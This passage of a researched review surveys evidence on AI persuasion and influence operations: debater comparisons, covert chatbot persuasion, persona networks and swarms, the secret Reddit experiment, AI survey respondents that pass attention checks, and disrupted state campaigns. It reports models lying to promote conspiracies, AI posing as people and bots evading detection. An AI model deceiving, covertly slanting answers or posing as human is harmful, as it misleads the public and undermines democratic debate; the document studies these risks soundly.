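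*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in text conversations, a fairer test than comparing it with a video. Participants discussed British policy with a partner without knowing whether it was a person or a model. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, fundraisers from a professional canvassing firm, and debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Four of the debaters were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win prizes of up to £1,000.

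The models won every comparison. The table gives percentage points, with each human effect measured against a control conversation.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 debaters returned and spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made more factual claims, but their one-point improvement could have been due to chance. No individual human scored higher than the AI's average.

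In a separate experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was also better than human canvassers at raising money. They gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. They tested the AI against canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The stakes were small, and about four and a half months later neither group gave detectably more from a new bonus.

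Changes in opinion lasted a little better. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which they could no longer distinguish from zero. Most of the effect of a single conversation had worn off, though even a small lasting change is more than most persuaders achieve.

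Changing people's opinions and getting them to act also appear to be different skills. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points, but that effects on attitudes did not correlate with effects on behaviour. The approach that best changes survey answers may therefore be the wrong one for getting people to sign a petition or vote.

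### Why the number of claims matters

The models' advantage over the debaters seems to come mostly from how much text they produce. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of about 1.7 either way.

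The restriction also reduced the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. Accurate claims alone accounted for only 75%, so false claims seem to have helped too. Both percentages come from comparing group averages, so they are weak evidence about any single conversation. The restriction changed length and speed as well as the number of claims, but in a model that included both word count and claim count, claim count was more closely associated with persuasion.

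*Just the Facts* found that halving the length of the AI's replies did not noticeably weaken its effect on conspiracy beliefs. This may still be compatible with Hackenburg and colleagues' results. They plotted the number of claims on a logarithmic scale, on which each halving reduces the effect by about the same number of points. A drop from 37 claims to 12 is about 1.6 halvings and lowered the effect by 4.2 points, so one halving would lower it by about 2.6 points, just under a fifth of the AI's full effect. Costello and colleagues had planned their experiment to detect a loss of half the effect, and could easily have missed a loss of a fifth.

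Other findings fit the theory less well. Chen, Kalla and Le gave models the same fact-heavy instruction that had worked best in the Science experiments. This made Claude slightly more persuasive but cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7. Asking a model for information doesn't guarantee information that persuades. Persuasion may also require fewer facts than the theory suggests. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes experiments with 1,514 Americans who believed conspiracy theories about the shooting of Donald Trump in 2024 or the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in 2025. The chatbot countered these beliefs within days of the events, when even investigators knew little. It could still question a participant's reasoning and admit what nobody knew yet.

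In *From People to Prompts*, Tomaino (2026) proposes a rival explanation based on the listener. Participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person and others to an AI. People who thought their partner was an AI argued back less, because they saw little point in trying to change its mind, and they ended up more persuaded. This could add to a chatbot's influence, but it can't explain why the AI beat the debaters, since nobody in that contest knew who was typing. The effect may also depend on the topic. When Chen, Kalla and colleagues had Claude argue about immigration, it was equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as a human or as an AI.

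### Is this manipulation?

Harari's claim is about manipulation, but these experiments measure persuasion. Simon says that persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulation uses deception to bypass that scrutiny. For example, a doctor who convinces a patient to get vaccinated by inventing a death in the next village is manipulating the patient, even if persuading them with real evidence would have led to the same decision.

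*Just the Facts* tests which of these a chatbot is doing. In two experiments with 2,193 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory, Costello and colleagues removed possible causes of the chatbot's success one at a time. In different versions, they told participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, told the AI to inform people rather than persuade them, or replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. None of these changes substantially reduced the effect, but forbidding the AI to use evidence and factual arguments did.

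This looks much more like persuasion than manipulation. The effect persisted even when participants were warned, whereas tricks tend to fail once the audience knows about them. Participants also credited facts and arguments more than warmth or storytelling, and changing your mind because of relevant evidence is no more a sign of manipulation than learning from a lecture is.

False evidence can be just as persuasive as true evidence. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. They told models to argue for or against the theory and allowed them to lie. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and the truth had no consistent advantage. Participants who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative and came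 away trusting AI more.

So in both cases the listener may be sensibly giving weight to what looks like good evidence, and whether manipulation has occurred depends mainly on the speaker. In the contest with the debaters, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether the listener felt lied to (a correlation of 0.05). Listeners are free to check the claims, but few could keep up with thirty-seven in about a quarter of an hour, which is more than two a minute. A chatbot could also mislead with only true statements by leaving out inconvenient facts, and a fact-checker who examined each claim separately would find nothing wrong.

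In the conspiracy experiments, a later correction reversed the false belief, and telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. Costello and colleagues also asked participants to write a mock social media post. Conversations that debunked a conspiracy improved these posts considerably, while conversations that promoted one had little effect on them. People who have been misled may therefore spread the idea less than their own ratings suggest. But all of these safeguards depend on whoever trains or instructs the model, and a propagandist can choose a different model.

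### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In the experiments so far, the purpose of the conversation was to argue. Most people open a chatbot for help with something else, such as an email or a recipe, so a company or government that wanted to influence them would have to do it during those conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how well this works in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

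The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The researchers registered the design in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards.

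Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. On a bell curve, that would take someone from the middle of the group to above about 51% of it. The single open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, more than ten times as much. On a simple question about supporting the policy, covert persuasion shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the open conversation shifted them by 21.

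This is the best evidence against the idea that a slightly biased chatbot could quietly reshape a nation's opinions. Repetition had very little effect here, although it is supposed to be the great advantage of a machine that people use every day. The obvious explanation is that people pay little attention to a remark about taxes in the middle of a household budget. A chatbot that pressed the point would reveal its bias.

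The experiment covered only one policy, however, and the chatbot waited for the subject to arise. It is therefore weak evidence about chatbots that raise a subject themselves or slant their answers on dozens of issues. The small effect is also imprecisely estimated. With about 1,050 people in each of the three groups, chance would typically produce a difference of around 0.04 standard deviations between any two groups. Adjusting for participants' earlier answers reduces this variation, but the true covert effect could still plausibly be twice the estimate, or close to zero.

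### Reach times effect

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because chatbots can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. A little arithmetic shows how much depends on this. The average shift in a population is roughly the reach of a message, meaning the share of people actually exposed to it, multiplied by its effect on those people:

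average shift = reach × effect

Covert persuasion that reached everyone would produce an average shift of 0.034 standard deviations. Open persuasion shifts the people it reaches by 0.36 standard deviations, so it would have to reach about 9.4% of the population (0.034 ÷ 0.36) to produce the same average shift. In a country with 50 million adults, that means 4.7 million people would each have to sit through a conversation.

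The accuracy of the threshold depends on the numbers used to calculate it. On the simple support question, it is 1 ÷ 21, or about 4.8%. It also falls if fewer people use the covert chatbot. If half the population used it, open persuasion would have to reach only about 4.7% on the first measure.

Campaigns can struggle to reach even that many. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an American campaign in 2026 in which only 1.7% of targeted voters replied to its chatbot's text messages. If every reply had led to a conversation with the full 21-point effect, support among all the targeted voters would have risen by less than 0.4 points. By this reckoning, whoever controls a popular chatbot could shift support more by covert means than a campaign could by texting strangers. One point is still a small shift, but some elections are decided by less.

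### The cost of getting someone to listen

Political scientists divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Most experiments pay people to receive the message and measure only whether they accept it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues estimated the cost of both steps. In their simulations, persuading one voter cost between $48 and $74 by chatbot and $100 by the usual campaign methods.

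Those estimates assumed that a chatbot was about as persuasive as an advertisement, and newer models are more persuasive. On the tuition question, the effect rose from about 13 points in the first study to 20.3 in the second. If the cost of recruiting each voter stayed the same and the improvement held on other issues, the cost would fall to roughly $31 to $47. Chen and colleagues warned, however, that campaigns could scale up their traditional methods much more easily. A campaign can buy a million more advertisement views in an afternoon, but it would need longer to recruit a million people willing to talk to a chatbot.

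Simon argues against alarm on the grounds that getting someone's attention is harder than being persuasive. In an article on AIhub, Rand similarly says of his own experiments that getting people to engage with a bot at all is a high bar. Tadepalli adds that people who volunteer for a study probably hold their views less firmly than most. A canvasser, by contrast, has to get the attention of people who did not volunteer and can close the door. People may also resent being approached. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), a study in which people in the United States and Britain imagined campaigners or chatbots contacting them, describes one penalty for using AI and another for trying to persuade.

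Simon's argument works well against a campaign that has to seek out voters, but less well against a company that owns a chatbot, because users come to it on their own. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk with general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. Someone who asks a chatbot how to vote, or which side is right about rent control, is already giving it the attention that a campaign would have to pay for. If one user in ten did this before an election and the answers all leaned the same way, the result might pass the 9.4% threshold without any advertising.

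This reply assumes that a slanted answer to a sincere question works about as well as an open argument, which nobody has shown for politics. The closest evidence comes from shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book through either a search engine or a chatbot, and secretly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. When the chatbot tried to persuade people, they chose sponsored books nearly three times as often. It was effective even though its aim was hidden, probably because people had come for a recommendation and were about to act on it.

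Most people have no loyalty to a book they haven't read, whereas many have voted for the same party for decades. But voters know almost nothing about some obscure contests and ballot measures, and asking for advice on those is much more like asking which book to choose. The timing would also help the persuader. An effect that mostly disappears within months is of little use long before an election, but plenty of people look up the candidates the night before they vote.

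## Machine accounts that pose as people

A fake neighbour in a local online group already has the members' attention, while a campaign that texts strangers has to compete for it. The persuasion experiments tested one speaker at a time, but someone who controls many accounts can also make an opinion look popular, which may persuade readers even if none of the accounts argues well. Humans direct this kind of influence, and it depends on readers believing the accounts are real people.

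### How a network of false people works

Suppose a company wants to stop a wind farm near a small town. One employee sets up thirty accounts and gives each a persona, a file with an invented person's age, job, street, opinions and earlier posts. A language model processes the file before writing each post, so an account posing as a retired nurse stays consistent. For weeks the accounts post about ordinary matters such as plumbers and dogs. When the wind farm comes up, several of them object for different reasons, such as noise, house prices or birds. Another says she had thought she was the only one who objected. If a real resident replies that modern turbines are quiet, the account can concede the point and object to the harm to birds instead.

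Someone who reads the thread may still like wind farms but now believe that the town doesn't. That can be enough to keep supporters quiet or change a councillor's vote. Agreement is usually reasonable evidence, because twelve neighbours who separately reach the same conclusion probably know something, but not if one person is behind all twelve accounts.

Suppose 20 real residents comment, 12 in favour and 8 against. Twelve objecting personas would turn a 60% majority in favour into an apparent 62.5% majority against. The same swing among 10,000 commenters would take 6,000 personas. A small number of personas can therefore distort a small group, but anyone who wants to distort a national debate this way has to infiltrate a great many small groups.

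Older networks of fake accounts used simple bots or human staff. Bots could post a slogan thousands of times, but the repetition exposed them, because detectors look for accounts whose activity is too similar to be a coincidence. Staff could hold a conversation, but each person could play only a few characters convincingly. A language model can write in thirty voices and reply to whatever people say.

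*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) uses the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign as its example of older, human-run influence campaigns. 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. The agency also wanted to spread distrust, which those measures may have missed.

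### How much of the swarm threat is forecast

The paper, which Science published as a policy article in January 2026, is the fullest statement of the threat. David Rand and Gordon Pennycook, who ran several of the persuasion experiments, are among its 22 authors. Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared aims while varying their wording, adapt to responses as they arrive, can work across platforms and need little human oversight.

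Parts of what the claim predicts already exist. In 2025 Anthropic exposed a business that sold political influence and used Claude to help run more than 100 personas. According to Candid.Technology, Claude wrote the comments and decided when an account should comment, like or share. Software Plaza reports that a structured file tracked each persona's activity and changing political views.

Influence campaigns that run with little human oversight are still mostly a forecast. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a digest of Anthropic's own safety tests, reports that Claude Mythos Preview needed substantial human direction and could not manage a network of personas effectively by itself. Those tests date from the spring of 2026, and later models may do better. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which is about Africa, also describes mixed teams of people and AI as more likely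 than fully autonomous campaigns, because effective operations still depend on local networks.

Schroeder and colleagues also expect that swarms may run millions of small tests and spread the winning messages at machine speed, or stay in a community long enough to alter its language and identity. They call the resulting harms conditional. These harms include floods of abuse that drive journalists and politicians out of public life, and doubts about election officials that make it easier to postpone a vote.

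Some of the harms would not require persuading anyone. If people suspect that most accounts are fake, they may retreat to private groups or dismiss real opponents as bots. Schroeder and colleagues point out that an operator might even welcome exposure, because it would spread this suspicion. The dangers they list are plausible and worth looking for, but the paper has little evidence on how often any of them happens.

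### The Reddit experiment

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post opinions for others to argue against and can give awards to comments that change their minds. According to The Decoder, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted 1,783 AI-written comments there over four months.

The researchers told the moderators that they had reviewed every comment for harm before posting it. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the moderators found that the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. According to Live Science, the researchers' draft paper put the AI comments at three to six times as persuasive as human ones, based on the awards they received.

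This is rare evidence from outside the laboratory. The AI comments had to compete with human ones, and nobody had paid the readers to take part. But people on this forum ask for counterarguments, so they were already willing to listen. Giving an award also takes almost no effort, and an award doesn't show that the new opinion lasted even a week. The ordinary users in the comparison were writing in their spare time, and some may not have been trying very hard. The result also doesn't test false consensus, because it counts the success of individual comments.

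The researchers had broken the forum's rule against AI comments and asked no one for consent. They apologised for breaking the rule but argued the subject was important enough to justify it. The university's ethics commission formally warned the lead researcher, but described the risks as minimal and declined to block publication. The researchers decided not to publish after a public outcry, as a university spokesperson confirmed in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025). Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. Its chief legal officer said neither the company nor the moderators had known about the work beforehand, according to 404 Media.

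The most striking field result on AI persuasion comes from an unpublished draft. The experiment behind it also did the kind of damage Dennett feared from counterfeit people. Sara Gilbert, research director at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether the forum's members would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could serve its purpose without that trust.

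### Machine answers in surveys

Opinion polls also tell people what others think, and politicians act on them. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI respondent to test whether online surveys could keep one out. He gave it a randomly drawn age, income, education and home state, along with a memory of its earlier answers. It moved the mouse like a person, took a realistic time to read, and made and corrected occasional typos.

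The program passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. One question told humans to type the number 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the program typed 17 every time. It also varied how much it appeared to know to suit its persona. Personas with a postgraduate degree named 95.5% of American state capitals correctly, while those who had not finished high school named 30%. Westwood showed that an operator could instruct such a program to skew a poll.

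This shows what an AI respondent can do, but not how many there are. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for AI respondents on seven survey platforms. They first tried 12 tests on several AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, then kept the five that best distinguished the agents from the people. One was a question in transparent text, which an AI agent reads but a person can't see, and another measured typing rhythm.

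Only 2.4% of the people they had met in person failed any of the five. Online, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on a service that recruits through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The difference between Prolific and the in-person group could be due to chance. Some of those who failed may have been people who pasted in text or looked up answers. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes earlier cases in which apparent bots were people abroad with poor English who answered surveys for money.

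The suspect answers changed the result when Zhang and colleagues asked participants whether it is ethical to use AI to complete surveys. The Mechanical Turk sample rated this much more acceptable than the in-person group did, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers removed everyone who had failed a test.

Prolific's staff are more confident. They had AI agents complete 125 surveys, and the company's checker caught all of them without flagging any of 124 human ones, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). Andrew Gordon, the lead author, called the media attention to Westwood's paper "a bit hyperbolic". He also co-wrote a letter with Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) arguing that Westwood overstates the threat. Prolific has an interest in the answer, but Zhang and colleagues independently reached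 a fairly similar conclusion about its platform.

Detection may get harder. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that programs that detect machine-written text did little better than chance against agents that took on a full persona, although the agents' behaviour still left traces. Zhang and colleagues also had an expert build an agent with full knowledge of their tests, and never caught it. The agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run for a $1 payment.

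That price should deter people who fill in surveys for money, but it would hardly deter a government. Adding 50 false respondents who all choose the same side to an evenly split poll of 1,000 people would create a lead of nearly five points, at a running cost of about $310. The greater obstacle is enrolling the false respondents. Zhang and colleagues found that the platforms with low failure rates have procedures that seem to prevent anyone from launching many agents. *Public opinion trends in American society* notes that surveys are safer still when they choose their respondents in advance or interview them face to face.

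### Operations that companies have caught

AI companies often see an influence operation while someone is still building it. Researchers rate the reach of such operations on the Breakout Scale, from Category One (content that stays in one community on one platform) to Category Six. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI describes others in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). The table compares five cases from these reports.

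| Operation | What the operators used AI for | Known audience | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns from China about American technology | Comments and cartoons for fake accounts | Little or no engagement | One |
| A French advertising agency's network | 8,913 articles for about 70 fake news sites, which over 250 fake commenters promoted | Little engagement | Two |
| A commercial platform aimed at Malaysia | Running about 1,000 fake accounts and a fake news site | No sign of a real audience | Two |
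| A Russian-run promotion of a false think tank | Social media posts and channel logos | Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each | Low Three |
| A Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic | Scripts, posts and staff contracts | Daily FM broadcasts | Four |

An operation's reach didn't increase with the number of fake personas it ran. The operation with a thousand accounts had no visible audience, and the one with the widest reach had a radio station. Anthropic likewise found that most of the content drew little or no real engagement and that operations reached the most people through state media.

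The Malaysian case is still the closest to the predicted swarm. Its operators combined census data with millions of voter records to target all 222 parliamentary constituencies. They aged each account before using it and regularly changed its internet address. Their software also let customers buy artificial views, and Anthropic saw a request for a million views on the prime minister's account. The operators' dashboard recorded millions of views and likes for one official, but Anthropic could not verify these figures.

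The quality of machine-written text doesn't seem to determine whether it attracts an audience. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that some AI-generated posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. Two Six Technologies, an American contractor, found that typical fake accounts from Russia and China received one like, share or other reaction for every 3 to 50 posts. But each year about 15 pro-Russian accounts with tens of thousands of followers averaged 17 to 22 reactions per post, at least fifty times the typical rate. Some of those reactions came from other fake accounts, though many were real.

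A covert campaign can do much better if it uses someone else's existing audience. Researchers at Clemson University tracked 11 false stories about President Volodymyr Zelenskyy of Ukraine that a Russian campaign known as Storm-1516 had planted, including one about a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery. Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill explained the method in an interview, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026). Hardly anyone had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before, so the researchers could measure the story's spread by counting posts on X that contained both words. In the week after it appeared, a story made up on average about 8% of all talk about Zelenskyy on the platform.

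This effect on conversation is large, but a count of posts includes those that mock or debunk the story, and it can't show whether anyone believed it. Linvill argues that changing what people talk about can be as powerful as changing their minds, because policymakers may mistake the talk for public opinion. The campaign usually spread its stories through social media influencers, so its success is weak evidence of what machine personas could achieve by themselves.

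### Elections from 2024 to 2026

Harari's one dated prediction was about machine-made political content in the 2024 American presidential race. The first half of the prediction, that such content would appear, came true on a modest scale. In January 2024, for example, a robocall imitating Joe Biden's voice urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary. An Iranian operation used ChatGPT to write articles and comments about the race, but most of its posts received minimal interaction, according to PulseAugur's *OpenAI disrupts Iranian influence operation using ChatGPT for political content*. There is no good evidence that machine-made content affected the result.

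In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence services described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the surprise winner, Călin Georgescu. It is unclear how many votes the campaign moved or what part AI played in it, but the suspicion of hidden influence helped overturn the election. In Moldova, a former editor at Russian state media used Claude to spread false claims about President Maia Sandu before the parliamentary election of September 2025, but her party kept its majority.

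Spending on AI-generated advertisements in American campaigns rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million by the November 2026 midterms, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that more than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. One advertisement showed the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed and his allies hidden in a Trojan horse, but El-Sayed won his Senate race in Michigan. A programmer in Texas told KPBS that he remembered thinking "this is so clearly fake" but couldn't recall any details.

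Foreign networks seem to have fared no better. The analysis firm Graphika told CNA that three groups of China-linked accounts on X drew most of their attention from within their own circles. A false video about James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, got further. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its claims during early voting, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, but Talarico still won.

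### Absent or unseen?

Sceptics expected something like this. In October 2023, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. False stories were already plentiful and cheap to produce, they wrote, but had limited influence because few people wanted them, so adding more would change little.

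Tadepalli makes the case again with three more years of evidence. He argues that if AI can out-argue champion debaters and every campaign and spy agency has access to it, the results should be visible. He notes that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject, from 2024, rated above Category Two, and that many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. He also argues that effective AI advertising in the midterms should have produced a late swing to the Republicans, but polls had underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races.

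The argument about polls is the weakest of these. If the advertisements had won Republicans one extra point, a four-point polling error in the other direction would have hidden it. Advertisements are also a poor test of persona networks, since everyone knows that an advertisement is meant to persuade. The record of failed operations is better evidence, because it covers several countries and years and the operators were trying hard.

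That record is biased, however, because it contains only operations that someone caught, and clumsy ones are presumably easier to catch. Anthropic stopped some operations before they could gather an audience, so their low ratings don't show how well they would have done. AI companies also can't see what people do with models they run on their own computers, and OpenAI notes that China's "cyber special operations" emphasise such models. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told CNA that people targeted by an operation have reason to keep quiet about it.

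The possibility that campaigns go undetected can't explain every missing effect. An operation that changes national opinion has to reach millions of people, and their posts, searches and conversations leave traces, as the Zelenskyy stories did. An unseen campaign is much more plausible in one town's Facebook group, or in a primary election with a few thousand voters. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) takes the middle position that AI can increase the quantity and improve the quality of foreign campaigns, but that their influence on public opinion remains in question.

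Better detection figures would help to settle the matter. Zhang and colleagues' survey research suggests how to get them, because they measured how often their tests missed known machines and how often they accused known people. Let f be the share of accounts that a test flags, s the share of machines that it catches and q the share of people that it flags by mistake. The true share of machines is then:

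share of machines = (f − q) ÷ (s − q)

On Prolific, the tests flagged 6% of respondents (f), and their false-positive rate for humans (q) was 2.4%. If the tests catch every machine, about 3.7% of respondents were machines. If they catch only a quarter, about 16% were. The 6% could therefore reflect a small problem or a serious one, and only trying the tests on realistic machines can show which.

Social media researchers could do the same. A platform could plant personas in communities whose members had agreed to it, without telling its detection team which accounts they were. The researchers could estimate s from the share of personas the team caught, and q from the accounts of people they had met. The team would then need to examine a random sample of ordinary accounts, because a sample of suspicious ones would bring back the original bias. Outside researchers should check the work. Schroeder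 and colleagues point out that fake accounts inflate the activity figures that platforms earn money from, so a platform may not want to find them all.

Such a count would still not show whether the fake accounts influence anyone. To test that, a platform that finds a network could hide its accounts immediately from a random half of the communities they had joined, and from the other half two weeks later. During those two weeks, researchers would ask members of both halves what they think about the issue and what they believe most others think. If the answers were the same in both halves, the network probably had little effect, at least in the short term. If only the answers to the second question differed, the network had created a false impression of consensus without yet changing anyone's mind.

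## Chatbots as the main source of news and facts

A chatbot that people trust for answers can reach them without fake accounts, because they come to it with their questions. Harari predicted in 2023 that people might put every question to one AI adviser and have little use for search engines or newspapers. This has not happened with news, but people have moved much further toward using chatbots to look up facts.

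### How many people ask

The best American figures come from *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a report on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. About half of adults used chatbots, and about a quarter used them daily. Around four in ten used them to search for information, but only 13% to get news. More adults, six in ten, said they read the summaries that search engines now place above their links.

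Other surveys find that few people rely on chatbots for news. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* reports that in 2025, 9% of Americans said they got news from chatbots often or sometimes, and fewer than 1% preferred them to other sources. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that weekly use for news across 48 countries and territories rose from 7% to 10% in a year, but only 1% of people called AI their main source. In the same survey, social media and video networks reached 54%, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026). Press Gazette reports that chatbot use for news is not rising in Britain or the United States.

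People who get news from chatbots tend to follow the news closely already. They most commonly ask follow-up questions, and a third ask whether a news source is reliable. Most use chatbots to supplement other sources. Use is higher among the youngest adults (17%) than the oldest (5%), so it may grow as the younger group ages.

These figures probably understate chatbots' influence on public affairs, because someone who asks a chatbot how tariffs work or whether a vaccine is safe may not think of the answer as news.

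### How a chatbot puts an answer together

In June 2026 Russia shelled a thousand-year-old monastery in Kyiv, and Kremlin-aligned accounts blamed Ukraine. Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" The language model has learned from large amounts of text about the war. Its developer has also trained it further, perhaps rewarding answers that correct a false premise. Before the model processes the question, the company's software adds a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that users don't normally see. The software may also search the web and add text from several pages. The model then writes an answer based on its training and the added text.

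| Step | Who has control | How slant or error can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Publishers of text, and the developer who selects from it | One side has published far more than the other |
| Later training | The developer, sometimes under government rules | Training rewards evasive or one-sided answers |
| System prompt | Whoever can edit it at the company | One new sentence changes the answers of every user |
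| Retrieved pages | The search engine, and people who write pages for it to find | The only page on the subject is false |
| Written answer | Nobody directly | The model drops a caveat or credits the wrong source |

Outsiders usually see only the answer and its links, so they often can't tell which step caused a problem. Most of the evidence below shows the slant more clearly than where it came from.

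### Slant that nobody ordered

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ordinary AI summaries can shift opinions by accident. The researchers had 1,912 Americans read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and student protests in 1968 that led to ethnic studies departments. Some read text from Wikipedia, and others read accurate summaries by GPT-4o, which the researchers had asked to write as a historian and teacher. Everyone then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

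Readers of the ordinary AI summaries averaged 3.57, compared with 3.47 for readers of Wikipedia. This difference of 0.1 points, or 0.14 standard deviations, is enough to move someone from the middle of the group to above about 56% of it. Summaries deliberately given a liberal framing produced a difference of 0.21 points, so the accidental slant had about half the effect of the intentional one.

This is the clearest evidence of undirected influence from a chatbot's factual answers, but it is fragile. The effect was not statistically significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately. The researchers tested only two events and measured opinions right after participants read the texts. Wikipedia isn't a neutral baseline, so the result shows that the two texts lean differently but not which is fair. Karell suggested in AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias* that such effects could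 compound in frequent users. The eight-week experiment with covert persuasion gives some reason to doubt this.

Shu and colleagues can't say whether the slant came from GPT-4o's training data or its later training. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues isolated the effect of the data. They searched a public collection of training text and found 3.1 million Chinese-language documents that matched media scripted or curated by the Chinese state. That was 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents, but the share reached 24% among those that mentioned political leaders or institutions.

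The researchers then gave an open model, Llama 2, extra training on state-coordinated articles. After only 6,400 articles, it gave a more pro-government answer than the original model nearly 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. Human judges also compared commercial models' answers to the same questions in both languages, and rated the Chinese answer more favourable to China's institutions and leaders in 75.3% of cases. Companies rarely disclose their training data, so the cause is less certain for commercial models than for Llama 2.

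The Chinese state directs its media, but it presumably wrote most of those articles for Chinese readers, so their influence on American models was probably unintended. Now that researchers have shown that such articles can influence models, governments have a reason to try it on purpose.

### Slant that the company or the state ordered

Chinese law makes developers responsible for their models' answers about politics. Rules from 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and companies to prevent illegal content by screening and retraining their models. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused to answer between 10% and 60% of the time, while the American models refused at most 2.8% of the time. Some answers were false.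 One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

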